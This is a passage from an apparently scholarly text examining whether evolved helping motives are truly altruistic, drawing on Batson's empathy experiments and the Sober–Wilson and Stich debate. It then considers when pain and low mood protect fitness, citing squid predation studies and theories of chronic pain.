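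Culture also affects whom people help. In studies that Goetz and colleagues review, Chinese and Japanese participants helped members of their own groups more than Americans did, while Americans gave more help to people outside their groups. An evolved preference for one's own group is compatible with this difference but can't explain it. Many of the other biases are compatible with more than one theory, since a familiar companion may be at once a relative, an exchange partner and a member of the same group. Tests that separate these relationships, as the fostering experiment separated familiarity from genetic relatedness, are therefore more informative than more evidence of a preference for friends over strangers.

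## Whether the evolved motive is for the other's sake

A rat that frees its cagemate may be acting to end its own distress, and the same could be true of the woman who stays with the lost boy in the station. She wants him to stop being afraid, but perhaps only because his crying upsets her, or because she would feel guilty if she left him to catch her train. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether all kindness is self-interested in this way. Evolutionary theory has supplied new arguments, and since about 1980 psychologists have tried to answer the question with experiments.

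### A version of egoism that could be false

Psychological egoism is the claim that all of a person's ultimate desires are for their own benefit. Egoists accept that people want others to be safe and happy, but hold that they want this only as a means to their own benefit. Hedonism is the version that allows just two ultimate desires, to get pleasure and to avoid pain. Other versions add survival, wealth, power or prestige. Because egoism covers every ultimate desire of every person, a single ultimate desire for another's good would refute it, so its opponents can agree that people are often selfish and that one act may have several motives.

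Egoism can seem impossible to refute because people confuse it with other claims. One is that people always do what they most want to do, which leaves open what they want. Another is that people are pleased when they get what they want. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call this the weak form of hedonism and contrast it with the strong form, in which pleasure is always the goal. Only the strong form is incompatible with altruism. The woman will be pleased when the boy's father arrives, but her pleasure may be a consequence of getting what she wanted rather than her goal.

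The size of a sacrifice doesn't show whether someone helps for the other person's sake. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may want to escape the shame of letting his comrades die, while someone who hugs a friend may want only to comfort her, even though the hug requires no sacrifice. Asking people why they helped isn't enough either because, as Batson and Shaw point out, they can be wrong about their own motives.

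Egoism could also be false without altruism being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* cites Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, who observed that people who seek revenge want someone else to be harmed. That desire is neither altruistic nor self-interested. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) adds two other motives of this kind, concern for a group as a whole and the wish to uphold principles such as justice. If the woman helped the boy purely because she thought it was her duty, egoism would be false, but she would have no ultimate desire for his good.

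### Sober and Wilson's argument from parental care

In *Unto Others*, the 1998 book that also contains the model of two groups of altruists described earlier, Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection is unlikely to have made people pure egoists. Their test case is parental care. Selection almost certainly shaped it, and a parent's care usually raises her own fitness, so the argument doesn't depend on whether biological altruism can evolve. They take hedonism as their opponent because they consider it the hardest version of egoism to refute. The philosopher Stich (2007), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, reconstructs their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

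1. Human children need years of care, and selection helped to produce parents who give it.
2. Parents give it because of their desires, including a desire that their children do well.
3. That desire could be ultimate, or it could be a means to the parent's own pleasure and relief from pain. A parent could also have both motives.
4. Selection tends to favour the design that was available in ancestral populations, that produced care most reliably and that used least energy.
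5. Direct concern was as available as hedonism and no more expensive, and it is more reliable.
6. So selection probably gave human parents some ultimate desire for their children's good.

An ultimate desire for a child to be helped needs no new concept, because a hedonist parent must already be able to believe that her child is in trouble and to want the child to be helped, if only as a means. This is a reply to someone who might object to the claim about availability because pleasure and pain are much older than human parenthood. Both kinds of parent should also need similar amounts of energy, since both have to keep track of how the child is doing. The argument therefore depends mainly on reliability.

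Suppose a mother wakes at night, hears her baby wheezing and believes that he needs help. If she wants him to be well for his own sake, this belief is enough to get her out of bed. If she is a hedonist of the simplest kind, the belief must first make her feel bad, and she must expect that helping him will end the feeling. Now suppose this hedonist has a fever and is too exhausted to feel much of anything. She still believes her baby is in trouble, but she has no distress to relieve and it is warmer in bed, so she doesn't help him. Even when she is well, her distress has to be strong enough to outweigh the discomfort of getting up.

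If the feeling failed to follow the belief 2% of the time, such a parent would neglect 20 of every 1,000 emergencies. Sober and Wilson think a parent with both motives would do better, because each motive can back up the other. Suppose direct concern is less dependable and fails 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, a parent with both motives would neglect 1 in 1,000 emergencies (0.02 × 0.05). If exhaustion tended to disable both motives at once, the second would help much less.

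Stich doubts that any of this would have led selection to favour direct concern. Fear also depends on a link between a belief and a feeling. People could have evolved an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, but they evolved an emotion instead. Fear must also be tuned to the right strength, since someone who meets a tiger has to fear it more than she fears stubbing her toe as she runs. If selection could do this for fear, it could do it for parental distress. Direct concern needs tuning as well, because it has to outweigh a parent's other ultimate desires. Backups have drawbacks, and selection does not always produce them, since people have only one heart and one liver.

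A hedonist could also help without feeling distress at the time. The feverish mother might get up because she expects to feel terrible in the morning if she doesn't, so the failing link in the example would make no difference to her.

### A belief that experience cannot change

Sober and Wilson have another argument, about learning, which Stich considers powerful. Suppose a hedonist father, who cares for his baby only because he believes it will make him feel better, gets up every night when the baby has colic. Nothing he tries works, and each time he goes back to bed feeling worse. He now has evidence against his belief, so he should gradually lose the desire to help, much as someone stops taking a medicine that doesn't work. A father who wants the baby to be well for its own sake may change his methods, but his desire doesn't depend on how he feels afterwards.

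Stich points out that the hedonist might instead conclude that he has not yet found the best way to help. But he could lose the crucial belief in other ways, such as by reasoning badly or because someone persuades him that he would feel fine if he left. He would then stop caring for the child altogether, which is much worse than neglecting it on 2% of nights.

However, the information that guides behaviour isn't always an ordinary belief. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers follow grammatical rules that they cannot state, and holding a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they talk. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke argue that infants have innate expectations about physical objects that still influence people who have learned better physics. Stich calls such states "sub-doxastic", meaning that they work like beliefs but evidence and argument can't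 change them. Selection might have given parents a state of this kind with the content "if I don't do what is best for my child, I will feel bad". The father with the colicky baby would then keep getting up, even if his experience contradicted it. His desire to help would still be a means to his own comfort, but it would be as dependable as direct concern.

Stich claims only that the evolutionary argument doesn't exclude this possibility, not that parents are actually like this. His objection succeeds against the argument from learning, but how reliably such a parent helps depends on the content of the fixed state. Suppose it is "if I feel bad because my child needs help, helping will make me feel better". This doesn't rule out other ways of feeling better. A parent who believed that a walk or a drink would work just as well would have no reason to help the child instead. To be as reliable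 as direct concern, an egoist design would also have to keep the parent from choosing these alternatives, which makes it more complicated than it first appears. The alternatives also suggest a way to test for egoism, by offering people an easier way to feel better than helping.

### Why the evolutionary argument stalled

The philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson in 2011, arguing that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to show that evolutionary theory has contributed nothing. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither* (2013), he acknowledges an impasse, because egoist designs can evolve to produce the same behaviour as altruist ones. To resolve it, he compares how much thinking each design requires, an approach he developed in 2016. A parent who sees her toddler walking towards a fire and wants him safe only has to work out how to stop him.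 An egoistic parent also has to connect his safety with her own good. This extra step takes time and attention, so selection would often favour a motive that doesn't require it.

This argument is better than the one from reliability, because it applies even if both parents always help in the end. But an egoist could save the effort by storing the conclusion "help my child" and acting on it directly. Schulz also accepts that selection for efficiency can lead to reflexes or learned habits of helping, which are neither egoistic nor altruistic. He has good grounds for doubting that people calculate their own advantage whenever they help, but it is less clear that an ultimate desire for another's good replaced the calculation.

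Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, raises a more general difficulty for Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument. They had rejected psychological experiments as inconclusive because a defender of egoism can always say that the helpers wanted to avoid guilt or enjoy a warm feeling. Brunero imagines a parent who always does what she believes is best for her children, but who has this policy only because it brings her such rewards. She behaves exactly like an altruist, so selection could not have favoured the altruist over her. If Sober and Wilson reply that the two would behave differently, an experiment should detect the difference. Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, likewise concludes that the evolutionary argument and the experiments rely on the same patterns of inference, so it is a mistake to accept one while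 rejecting the other.

Brunero's dilemma has a gap. If altruists helped their children 1% more often than egoists, the difference could matter a great deal over hundreds of generations, but an experiment with a few dozen students would be too small to detect it. An experimenter can also create situations that ancestral parents seldom met, and these may reveal a difference in motive that had no effect on those parents' fitness. But nobody has measured how much more often altruists would help. Until someone does, evolutionary theorists are comparing imagined designs, and a defender of egoism can always imagine a better egoistic one.

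The choice of parental care is also a limitation. *Review of Unto Others* objects that parental care is the least puzzling kind of human caring and the easiest to explain by ordinary selection. Concern for one's own baby would be enough to refute egoism, but it would not show what moves a person to help a stranger. The parental-care account holds that compassion for adults grew out of the response to infants. This makes it plausible that compassion extends to strangers, but it does not show that the motive stays the same when it does.

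### Batson's experiments

Batson and Shaw use a story about two colleagues to explain how behaviour can reveal an ultimate goal. Suzie is unusually friendly to Frank, who has money, shortly before a concert she wants to attend. He can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her. Then her father sends her two tickets. She no longer needs Frank to get to the concert, so she walks past him and invites John. In general, people will bypass a means if they find an easier way to reach their goal, but they can't bypass the goal itself.

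The same reasoning applies to helping. In-Mind's *Altruism* sets out the prediction that if people who feel concern help only to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, they should help less when they can easily leave the sufferer. If they want the suffering to end, leaving would not give them what they want.

In 1981 Batson and colleagues asked 44 female students to watch another student, Elaine, receive electric shocks during a memory task. Elaine was really an actor on videotape. She reacted badly to the shocks and explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her afraid of them. The experimenter then asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place. If they refused, half the observers could leave after watching two of the ten trials, while the others had to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each observer a questionnaire that made Elaine's values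 and interests seem either very similar to the observer's own or very different.

Another experiment varied empathy without changing anything about Elaine. The researchers gave everyone a placebo and described its supposed side effects. Women who expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive attributed their tender feelings to the pill and thought of their response to Elaine as mostly distress. Women who expected it to make them uneasy attributed their distress to the pill and thought of their response as mostly empathy.

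Miho Toi and Batson used a milder case in 1982. Students heard a recorded interview with Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and needed someone to go through her lecture notes. The researchers had told them either to imagine how she felt or to listen objectively. Escape was easy if Carol was studying at home, and hard if she would soon be back in their class. The table shows the percentage who agreed to help.

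| Experiment | People per group | Easy escape, low empathy | Easy escape, high empathy | Hard escape, low empathy | Hard escape, high empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaine, with similarity varied | 11 | 18% | 91% | 64% | 82% |
| Elaine, with the pill | 12 | 33% | 83% | 75% | 58% |
| Carol | 21 | 33% | 71% | 76% | 81% |

When escape was easy, people with little empathy mostly left, while those who felt a lot of empathy mostly helped. This is strong evidence against the idea that the helpers only wanted to get away from an upsetting sight.

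The groups were small, so in the first experiment one person changes a rate by nine percentage points. A reader commenting on *not for the sake of selfishness alone*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, also suspected that the swing from 18% to 91% was so large because the dissimilar Elaine seemed morally repellent. That could explain part of the result in the first row, but it can't explain the other two rows, where everyone heard the same facts about the victim.

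### Guilt, mood and other private rewards

Sober and Wilson objected that a woman who walked away from Elaine might still have had to live with guilt and unpleasant memories. If empathy makes these worse, she might help in order to avoid them. Batson has replied that experiments had already ruled out the egoistic explanations they offer.

One possibility is that people who feel empathy are more afraid of what others will think if they refuse. In a study of this idea, researchers told some students that others would know whether they had offered to help, and told the rest that nobody would. Study notes titled *doris and stitch moral psychology* give the average scores for the help they offered:

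| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Others would know | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Nobody would know | 1.29 | 2.44 |

People were less generous when others would know, whereas fear of disapproval should have made them more generous. This is evidence against that explanation, but an altruistic motive doesn't predict the difference either, because the need was the same in both cases.

Private guilt is harder to exclude because it doesn't depend on an audience. In one of several tests reported in 1988, Batson and colleagues gave people a good excuse for refusing to help by letting them see that most others had already refused. The excuse should have reduced guilt. It reduced helping among people who felt little empathy but made little difference among those who felt a lot. People might also help to avoid unpleasant memories of the person in need. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this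 by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget the person. Those who felt empathy still tended to help.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better. He and his colleagues gave participants an inactive pill and told some of them that it would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so that helping could not improve it. As he had predicted, empathy did not increase helping among these participants. But Batson and colleagues found in 1989 that people who felt empathy were just as willing to help when they expected to watch a cheerful film, which should have given them an easier way to feel better. The results conflict, perhaps because a strange claim about a drug distracts people from the person in need.

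Each of these experiments excludes only one reward, so an egoist can still propose a combination of rewards or a new one. Brunero thinks many such proposals would not establish egoism even if the rewards were real. If Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes it will make her mother happy, she wants his health as a means to an end. Barry simply wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives him a warm feeling, but he isn't using his father's health to get the feeling because he has no belief connecting the two. A heroin addict who helps people in exchange for heroin, however, believes that helping will get him the drug, so he isn't an altruist.

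Brunero is right that a reward need not be a motive. But he assumes that such a motive requires an ordinary belief, when Stich's fixed states could play the same role without the helper being aware of them. Piaia Mendonca Junior (2023), in *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*, concludes that defining altruism by ultimate desires makes the dispute virtually impossible to settle. This is too pessimistic about the versions of egoism that make predictions, several of which have failed. It may be correct about an egoism in which an unconscious expectation of reward produces the same behavior as concern for others in every possible situation.

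### Self-other merging and larger studies

In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues suggested that people who feel close to someone begin to see part of themselves in that person, so helping the other is partly helping themselves. This objection doesn't involve a reward after helping. Piccinini and Schulz list this work among contemporary denials that anyone has ultimate altruistic desires.

Cialdini's group asked students to imagine a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative facing a problem such as eviction. Students rated their concern and their willingness to help. They also rated their sense of "oneness" with the person, partly by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Both concern and willingness to help rose with closeness. When the researchers controlled for oneness, concern no longer predicted willingness to help.

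The students only imagined what they would do. Concern and oneness also rise together, which makes their effects difficult to separate statistically. It is also unclear what the circles measure. A student may choose heavily overlapping circles for her brother because she loves him, without thinking she is him. Someone who believed she was the lost boy would not crouch down and ask his name. In their own experiments the same year, Batson and colleagues found that merging did not explain why empathy led to helping.

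William McAuliffe and colleagues tested this again in 2018 in a large, preregistered online experiment. Concern for a distressed person predicted how supportive participants' messages were, while self-focused emotions and self-other overlap did not explain their helping. Telling people to imagine the sufferer's feelings, as Toi and Batson had done, did not clearly increase concern compared with giving no instructions, but telling them to stay objective reduced it. In 2020 McAuliffe and colleagues combined many earlier experiments and found the same pattern.

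So the "high empathy" students who heard about Carol were probably responding as people normally do, and the "low empathy" students were holding back their concern. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups, and it suggests that concern is a common first response to another's suffering. The online experiment supports the link between concern and helping, but it didn't vary the ease of escape, so it provides little evidence on whether the small early studies exaggerated that effect.

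### Where an ultimate desire to help could come from

Piccinini and Schulz argue that even if some people have ultimate desires for another's good, it still matters how those desires arose. They classify a motive both by what the person wants and by the process that made them want it. They call a process egoistic if selection favoured it only because it increased its bearer's own reproduction, and altruistic if selection favoured it at least partly because it increased the reproduction of others.

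| What the person ultimately wants | Altruistic or unselected process | Egoistic process |
|---|---|---|
| Another's good | Classical altruism | Nonclassical altruism |
| Neither their own good nor another's | Impersonal agency | Impersonal agency |
| Their own good | Egoism | Egoism |

A mother's inborn tendency to want her crying baby soothed is an example of classical altruism. Nonclassical altruism arises mainly through learning from rewards. Soldiers, for example, come to care about their comrades through training, discipline and shared danger, as the group rewards loyalty and punishes disloyalty. A soldier's desire for his friend to live may become as sincere as a brother's. He acquired this desire through rewards, but they are not what he now wants.

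The two kinds of altruism match two of the solutions to the helper's decision problem described earlier. Classical altruism is the inborn desire to help, which Piccinini and Schulz expect towards needy offspring, reproductive partners and perhaps injured members of one's group. Nonclassical altruism is the learned desire to help, which suits cases where local conditions determine whether helping is worthwhile. Rewards strengthen a desire that already exists, so something else must first produce it. Calculated self-interest can rarely do this, so Piccinini and Schulz think the original desire usually comes from classical altruism.

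One proposed test of the theory is to reward people for wanting to help non-relatives while strengthening the bond between them, for example with oxytocin. If the theory is right, the desire to help should last long after the rewards stop.

Their argument makes it unlikely that people help mainly by working out what is in their own interest. It is less effective against Stich's egoist, who calculates very little because she has a fixed expectation that she will feel bad unless she helps. Piccinini and Schulz partly answer this by arguing that an egoist whose feelings track her own reproduction will refuse some sacrifices for relatives that would increase her inclusive fitness. For example, she might not give up having children to raise her orphaned niece. But if selection could give people a desire for a niece's good, it could presumably also make them miserable when the niece suffers.

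Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, questions whether biological evolution produced these desires. He grants for the sake of argument that Batson has shown that altruism exists, though he remains not fully convinced. But he notes that Batson's participants were all American and nearly all college students, who are often unusual in cross-cultural comparisons. Their altruism might be as local as skill at throwing an American football.

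Stich illustrates how this could happen with the example of Emma, who obeys her community's moral rules as a child because she believes God will punish her if she doesn't. Later she loses the belief but still wants to follow some of the rules for their own sake. The philosopher Chandra Sripada proposed that selection gave people a mechanism for acquiring ultimate desires like Emma's, because following local rules helps people coordinate. If a community's rules require people to help, its members will acquire ultimate desires to help. Selection would explain the mechanism, but we would also need the community's history to explain the altruism. Stich allows that other altruistic desires, such as a parent's concern for a child, may be innate.

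Emma's case does not quite establish what Stich needs. Wanting to obey the rule "comfort lost children" differs from wanting the lost child to feel better. If Emma would be just as satisfied following a rule that did nobody any good, her motive is closer to duty than to altruism. For Stich's argument to work, norms would have to change whose welfare she cares about, as well as which actions she feels she must perform. This seems possible, since people who grow up with different rules pity different animals, but those rules may only direct a concern they already had.

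Stich wants researchers to adapt Batson's experiments for other societies and to learn more about those societies' norms of helping. The most useful cases would involve people in need whom local norms don't require anyone to help. If participants who felt concern for them still stayed to help when they could easily leave, norms alone could not explain it. If they left, and helped only people their norms required them to help, Stich's suggestion would look much stronger.

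## When suffering lowers fitness and when it protects it

A compassionate person wants someone else's suffering to end, but the suffering may be protecting the sufferer. A boy with a broken ankle keeps his weight off it because it hurts. If a stranger could switch off the pain, the boy might walk on it. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, quote Darwin on both effects. Prolonged suffering, he wrote, "causes depression and lessens the power of action", but suffering is also "well adapted to make a creature guard itself" against sudden danger.

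### Weighing the damage avoided against the losses

Suffering affects fitness mainly by changing what an animal does. It benefits the animal if it makes it pull away, rest a wounded limb or avoid the same danger later. Others may also come to help if they notice. Against this, the animal loses chances to feed, mate and move about, and long periods of stress can damage its health. Leaving aside any help from others, suffering protects fitness when

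**p × e × H > k × T**

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, H is the fitness the animal would lose if it ignored a real threat, and e is the share of that harm its response prevents. The animal loses k fitness for each day of suffering, and T is the number of days. The comparison is with the same animal in the same danger but without the suffering. An injured animal in pain usually does worse than a healthy one, but the injury may account for the entire difference.

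Suffering can lower fitness overall if it lasts too long. Suppose a fox tears a muscle, and each day it rests, it loses 1 unit of fitness from missed hunting. The first day of rest prevents 10 units of further damage, the second prevents 5, and the benefit keeps halving. The fourth day is still worthwhile because it prevents 1.25 units, but the fifth prevents only 0.625. If pain keeps the fox resting for four days, the fox ends up 14.75 units better off than if it had felt no pain. If pain keeps it resting for 20 days, the whole gain is gone, and every further day leaves it worse off than a fox without pain.

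Suffering is also a loss if no action can help, because e is then zero. An animal can scratch off a tick, but it can do nothing about a worm in its gut. A false alarm is a loss too, because the animal gives up food or rest for nothing. Other species sometimes cause pain out of proportion to the damage. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (Lozo, Aktipis and Alcock, 2025) describes a component of honeybee venom that makes the victim's body release substances that activate pain receptors, and stingray wounds that hurt far more than expected for their size. The pain of a bee sting drives off an attacker many times the bee's size, so the bee gains from it even if the attacker loses a meal.

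Finally, the environment may have changed since selection shaped the pain response. A patient lying in a clean bed with a stitched wound gains little from pain that would have stopped an ancestor from tearing the wound open. H is now smaller, but the pain may be just as strong.

Pain can lower an animal's fitness by distracting it from danger. Trout normally keep away from unfamiliar objects. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes an experiment in which trout with acid injected into their lips stopped keeping away, while trout injected with saline, or with acid and morphine, still avoided the object. The researchers suggested that pain had distracted the fish from the object. If the object had been dangerous, this could have killed them.

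Animals also feel less pain when pain would be especially harmful. Nesse and Schulkin explain that in severe danger the body releases endorphins, which reduce pain when an animal must act despite its injuries. A gazelle with a torn leg does better to run while a lion is chasing it and rest the leg afterwards.

### What happens without pain

According to Nesse and Schulkin, people born unable to feel pain accumulate damage to their skin and joints, become deformed, have difficulty moving and die early. Burns and knocks cause only some of this damage. Most people often shift their weight when they sit or stand, usually without noticing, which relieves pressure on their joints and keeps blood flowing to their skin. People who can't feel pain lack the motivation to make these movements.

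People who lose the ability to feel pain later in life have similar problems. Syphilis can destroy the nerve pathways for pain, and patients' joints then break down because the patients no longer move to protect them. People with leprosy can burn their flesh to the bone while smoking a cigarette. The leprosy bacterium invades the cells that support nerve fibres and makes the fibres degenerate, which, according to Lozo and colleagues, helps the bacterium survive. Pain-sensing neurons also set off immune responses, so a microbe that silences them may be harder to clear. But some bacteria benefit from increasing pain. *Streptococcus pyogenes* activates neurons that cause severe pain and also release a substance that weakens the immune response to the bacterium.

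Disorders that leave people unable to feel pain are strong evidence that an animal needs some system for avoiding injury. They are weaker evidence that it needs felt pain, because most of them also remove nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and because people shift in their chairs long before anything hurts. But adults with these disorders can see their wounds and know that fire is dangerous, and this knowledge evidently doesn't protect them well enough, so something more urgent than information seems to be necessary.

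The usual amount of pain is also not necessarily the best amount. Nesse and Schulkin report that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in people's sensitivity to pain, so selection can act on it. But someone who is very sensitive to heat may be fairly insensitive to pressure, which suggests that no single mechanism sets sensitivity to every kind of pain.

### The smoke detector principle

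Disorders of excessive pain are far more common than disorders of insufficient pain. Nesse explains this with what he calls the smoke detector principle. If a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger does a great deal, selection should allow many false alarms. People accept a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they want one that never misses a fire.

Suppose responding to a possible injury lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit, while ignoring a real one lowers it by 100. If the chance that the injury is real is p, ignoring it lowers fitness by 100p on average. Responding is therefore better when p is above 1%, assuming the response prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold rises to 2%.

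Suppose the animal meets 100 possible threats, each with a 5% chance of being real. If it responds to all of them, it loses 100 units, and if it ignores them all, it loses 500 on average. Always responding leaves it 400 units better off on average, even though about 95 of its responses achieve nothing. A useful system can therefore produce useless episodes of pain, just as helping strangers can benefit the helper on average when most of the favours bring no return.

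As evidence, Nesse and Schulkin point out that people can often take painkillers safely. The principle predicts this because someone who blocks a single response in the example has a 95% chance of no harm. But painkillers would also be safe if the body regulated pain badly, so their safety doesn't show that the false alarms are worth having. Long use is sometimes harmful. When patients take anti-inflammatory drugs for osteoarthritis, their joints tend to deteriorate faster, although people with worse joints may also take more of the drugs.

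The principle explains frequent pain better than long-lasting pain. If the response lasts 60 days and lowers fitness by 1 unit a day, the animal should respond only when the chance of real danger is above 60%. Pain that continues for months must therefore either prevent a great deal of harm or have some other explanation.

An injury can make alarm more worthwhile. Suppose a passing fish has a 0.5% chance of attacking a healthy squid and a 3% chance of attacking an injured one. If the fitness losses are the same as before, only the injured squid should flee. Animals commonly become more responsive to touch or threat after an injury, which researchers call sensitization.

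### Injured animals and predators

Crook, Dickson and colleagues (2014), in *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk*, tested whether sensitization helps squid survive. They cut off the end of one arm and, six hours later, gave black sea bass, a natural predator, access to the squid for 30 minutes. Walters (2018), in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, explains that some squid received an injection of magnesium chloride into the arm before the cut. This blocked nerve activity during the injury and prevented sensitization, but wore off long before the squid met the fish. Uninjured squid went through a sham procedure with or without the injection.

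| Squid | Killed during the encounter |
|---|---|
| Injured, with anaesthetic | 81% |
| Injured, without anaesthetic | 55% |
| Uninjured, with anaesthetic | 25% |
| Uninjured, without anaesthetic | 20% |

The bass pursued injured squid from further away, although human observers could see no difference between injured and uninjured ones. Injured squid began to defend themselves earlier unless they had been given the anaesthetic, which prevented them from becoming sensitized. Injury raised the death rate by 35 percentage points in squid without the anaesthetic and by 56 points in squid with it. The anaesthetic made little difference to uninjured squid, so the additional deaths among injured ones probably didn't happen because it slowed them down.

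This was the first direct evidence in any animal that sensitization improves survival. However, the researchers measured only half an hour in a tank with predators. Walters reports that an arm injury sensitizes squid for at least two days. During that time, a sensitized squid in safer water might lose more by feeding and mating less than it gains by being alert, but nobody has measured both the loss and the gain.

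In squid, the response to injury seems to serve general alertness more than protection of the wound. They react most strongly to the sight of an approaching object. After an injury to one fin, nociceptors in both fins fire without any stimulus, so their firing can give the brain little information about where the wound is. No one has seen squid tend an injured arm, while octopuses in a similar experiment held theirs in their beaks for at least ten minutes.

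Perrot-Minnot, Banchetry and Cézilly (2017), in *Anxiety-like behaviour increases safety from fish predation in an amphipod crustacea*, gave small freshwater crustaceans three two-second electric shocks over ten minutes. When placed in a brightly lit box with a shelter, the shocked animals spent more time in the shelter than unshocked ones. The effect lasted at least 45 minutes and had mostly gone by 90. A drug that reduces anxiety in vertebrates weakened the effect at the higher of two doses. The shocks did not change how much the animals swam, so physical weakness probably does not explain the hiding.

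The researchers then put groups of ten crustaceans in a tank with a shelter and added a goldfish for 15 minutes. Each goldfish hunted shocked and unshocked groups on different days. The researchers chose goldfish because the crustaceans had no experience of them and would not react to their smell. The fish ate fewer of the shocked crustaceans, with an effect size of 0.36 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every shocked group lost fewer members than every unshocked group.

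This experiment shows that a bad experience can lead to protective behaviour even after the original danger has gone. But hiding from a fish would presumably protect an animal whatever made it hide. The researchers did not measure how much food or how many matings the animals lost by hiding, and they call for research on those losses.

In mammals the evidence is less direct. *Persistent nociceptor hyperactivity as a painful evolutionary adaptation* (Walters, Crook and colleagues) describes mice with lasting pain from a partly cut nerve, which could take a long or a short route to food. When the short route smelled of fox urine, they were more likely than healthy mice to avoid that route. This caution would help an injured mouse if a fox were nearby, but the experiment included no fox and so did not measure survival. If a mouse smelled fox urine every day but never met a fox, the same caution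 could lower its fitness overall.

### Why pain can last for years

About 10% of Americans report severe chronic back pain. Doctors usually regard chronic pain as a malfunction, because it can continue long after an injury has healed. In *Adaptive mechanisms driving maladaptive pain* (2019), Walters argues that mechanisms that evolved to protect badly injured animals can drive chronic pain. He explains that predators and aggressive members of the same species often attack animals that move awkwardly. An animal that has lost a foot remains an easier target for the rest of its life, so lasting pain and anxiety could help by keeping it cautious.

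Pain could increase an animal's fitness even if it reduced the number of young the animal could have. Suppose an animal has a 30% chance of being killed before it next breeds. Pain lowers that risk to 20%, but the animal has 5% fewer young if it survives. Its expected number of young is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 of what it would be with certain survival and no pain, compared with 0.70 without pain. Where there are no predators, the same pain gives no protection and reduces the animal's expected number of young by 5%.

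Walters and colleagues draw some of their evidence from anatomy. In mammals, the cell bodies of nociceptors lie in clusters beside the spinal cord, where bone protects them, and they can keep firing after an injury has cut their fibres. Doctors anaesthetised these clusters in people with amputated limbs, using a dose that silenced the cell bodies but let other signals through. This quickly relieved phantom limb pain, though only temporarily, as expected. The result is good evidence about what keeps the pain going, but a complex and persistent mechanism isn't necessarily useful in every condition that activates it.

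All the animals known to have persistently overactive nociceptors after injury have probably faced many predators in their recent evolution. Naked mole-rats, which live underground and are relatively safe, have far fewer nociceptors in their skin than most mammals and several other traits that should limit lasting pain. But their insensitivity to acid could instead be explained by the stale air they live in, which is full of carbon dioxide that forms acid in the body. Nobody has directly tested whether their nociceptors become persistently overactive after an injury, so the comparison provides only modest support for the idea that lasting pain protects injured animals from predators.

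Selection could not have favoured chronic pain as a response to spinal cord injury. In *Nociceptors as chronic drivers of pain and hyperreflexia after spinal cord injury*, Walters points out that this injury almost always kills mammals that have no medical care. He suggests that it triggers a response that evolved for severe injuries elsewhere in the body.

Nesse and Schulkin offer another explanation, in which sensitization reinforces itself. It makes sense for repeated damage to lower the pain threshold, because the animal evidently needs more protection. But a lower threshold makes further pain more likely, which can lower the threshold again. If each bout of pain sets off half a further bout on average, one injury leads to two bouts in all. If each sets off 0.9 of a bout, the total is ten, and if each sets off one or more, the pain never dies away. Nesse and Schulkin speculate that selection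 produced safeguards against this and that chronic pain develops when they fail or when drugs disrupt them.

A 2025 study of mice that had recovered from a foot injury fits this explanation. When researchers exposed them to the scent of a predator, they had higher levels of stress hormones than uninjured mice, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Past injuries heighten fear, pain in stressful situations, study indicates*. EARA's *Trauma primes brain to overreact to stress* reports that they also developed pain in both hind paws, including the uninjured one, and that it lasted more than six months. It is hard to see how six months of pain in a healthy paw could do a mouse more good than harm. But Walters could reply that in the wild the scent of a predator usually means predators live nearby, so a previously injured mouse might benefit from staying alert.

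Modern conditions may worsen chronic pain. Nesse and Schulkin mention sitting for long periods, painkillers, and the much larger number of menstrual cycles in modern women, which may contribute to pelvic pain. In one study, repeated doses of opioids prolonged rats' pain after surgery. If modern conditions contribute to chronic pain, it should be rarer among hunter-gatherers, but Nesse and Schulkin found no good data on this, and back and joint pain are common everywhere.

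The three explanations are compatible, and one patient's pain may involve all of them. Walters (2023), in *Exaptation and Evolutionary Adaptation in Nociceptor Mechanisms Driving Persistent Pain*, accepts that mechanisms that once helped animals survive may be maladaptive for modern humans. His account is most convincing for the hours and days after an injury, where the squid experiment directly supports it, and less convincing for years of back pain in people who were never badly injured. If he is right, pain should generally last longer after injuries that permanently impair movement than after those that heal completely. If the cause is runaway sensitization, there is no reason to expect this difference, because the pain would sustain itself.

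### Low mood

Nesse and Schulkin extend the argument to mild low mood, which may help when action is useless or dangerous. A sick animal that loses interest in its surroundings saves energy for its immune system and avoids fights it would probably lose. Someone whose efforts keep failing may do better to wait, try something else or give up. But a person who has invested years in a goal and sees no alternative may keep pursuing it while becoming more depressed. He suffers the harm of low mood without its main benefit, which is getting him to stop.

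The evidence is stronger for the causes of low mood than for its benefits. Up to a third of patients treated with interferon, an immune signal, become severely depressed. This links mood to the body's response to infection, but it doesn't show that depression helps anyone recover. Such severe symptoms may be a malfunction of a milder response. No experiment on low mood has measured survival as the squid experiment did.

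### Nociception and felt suffering

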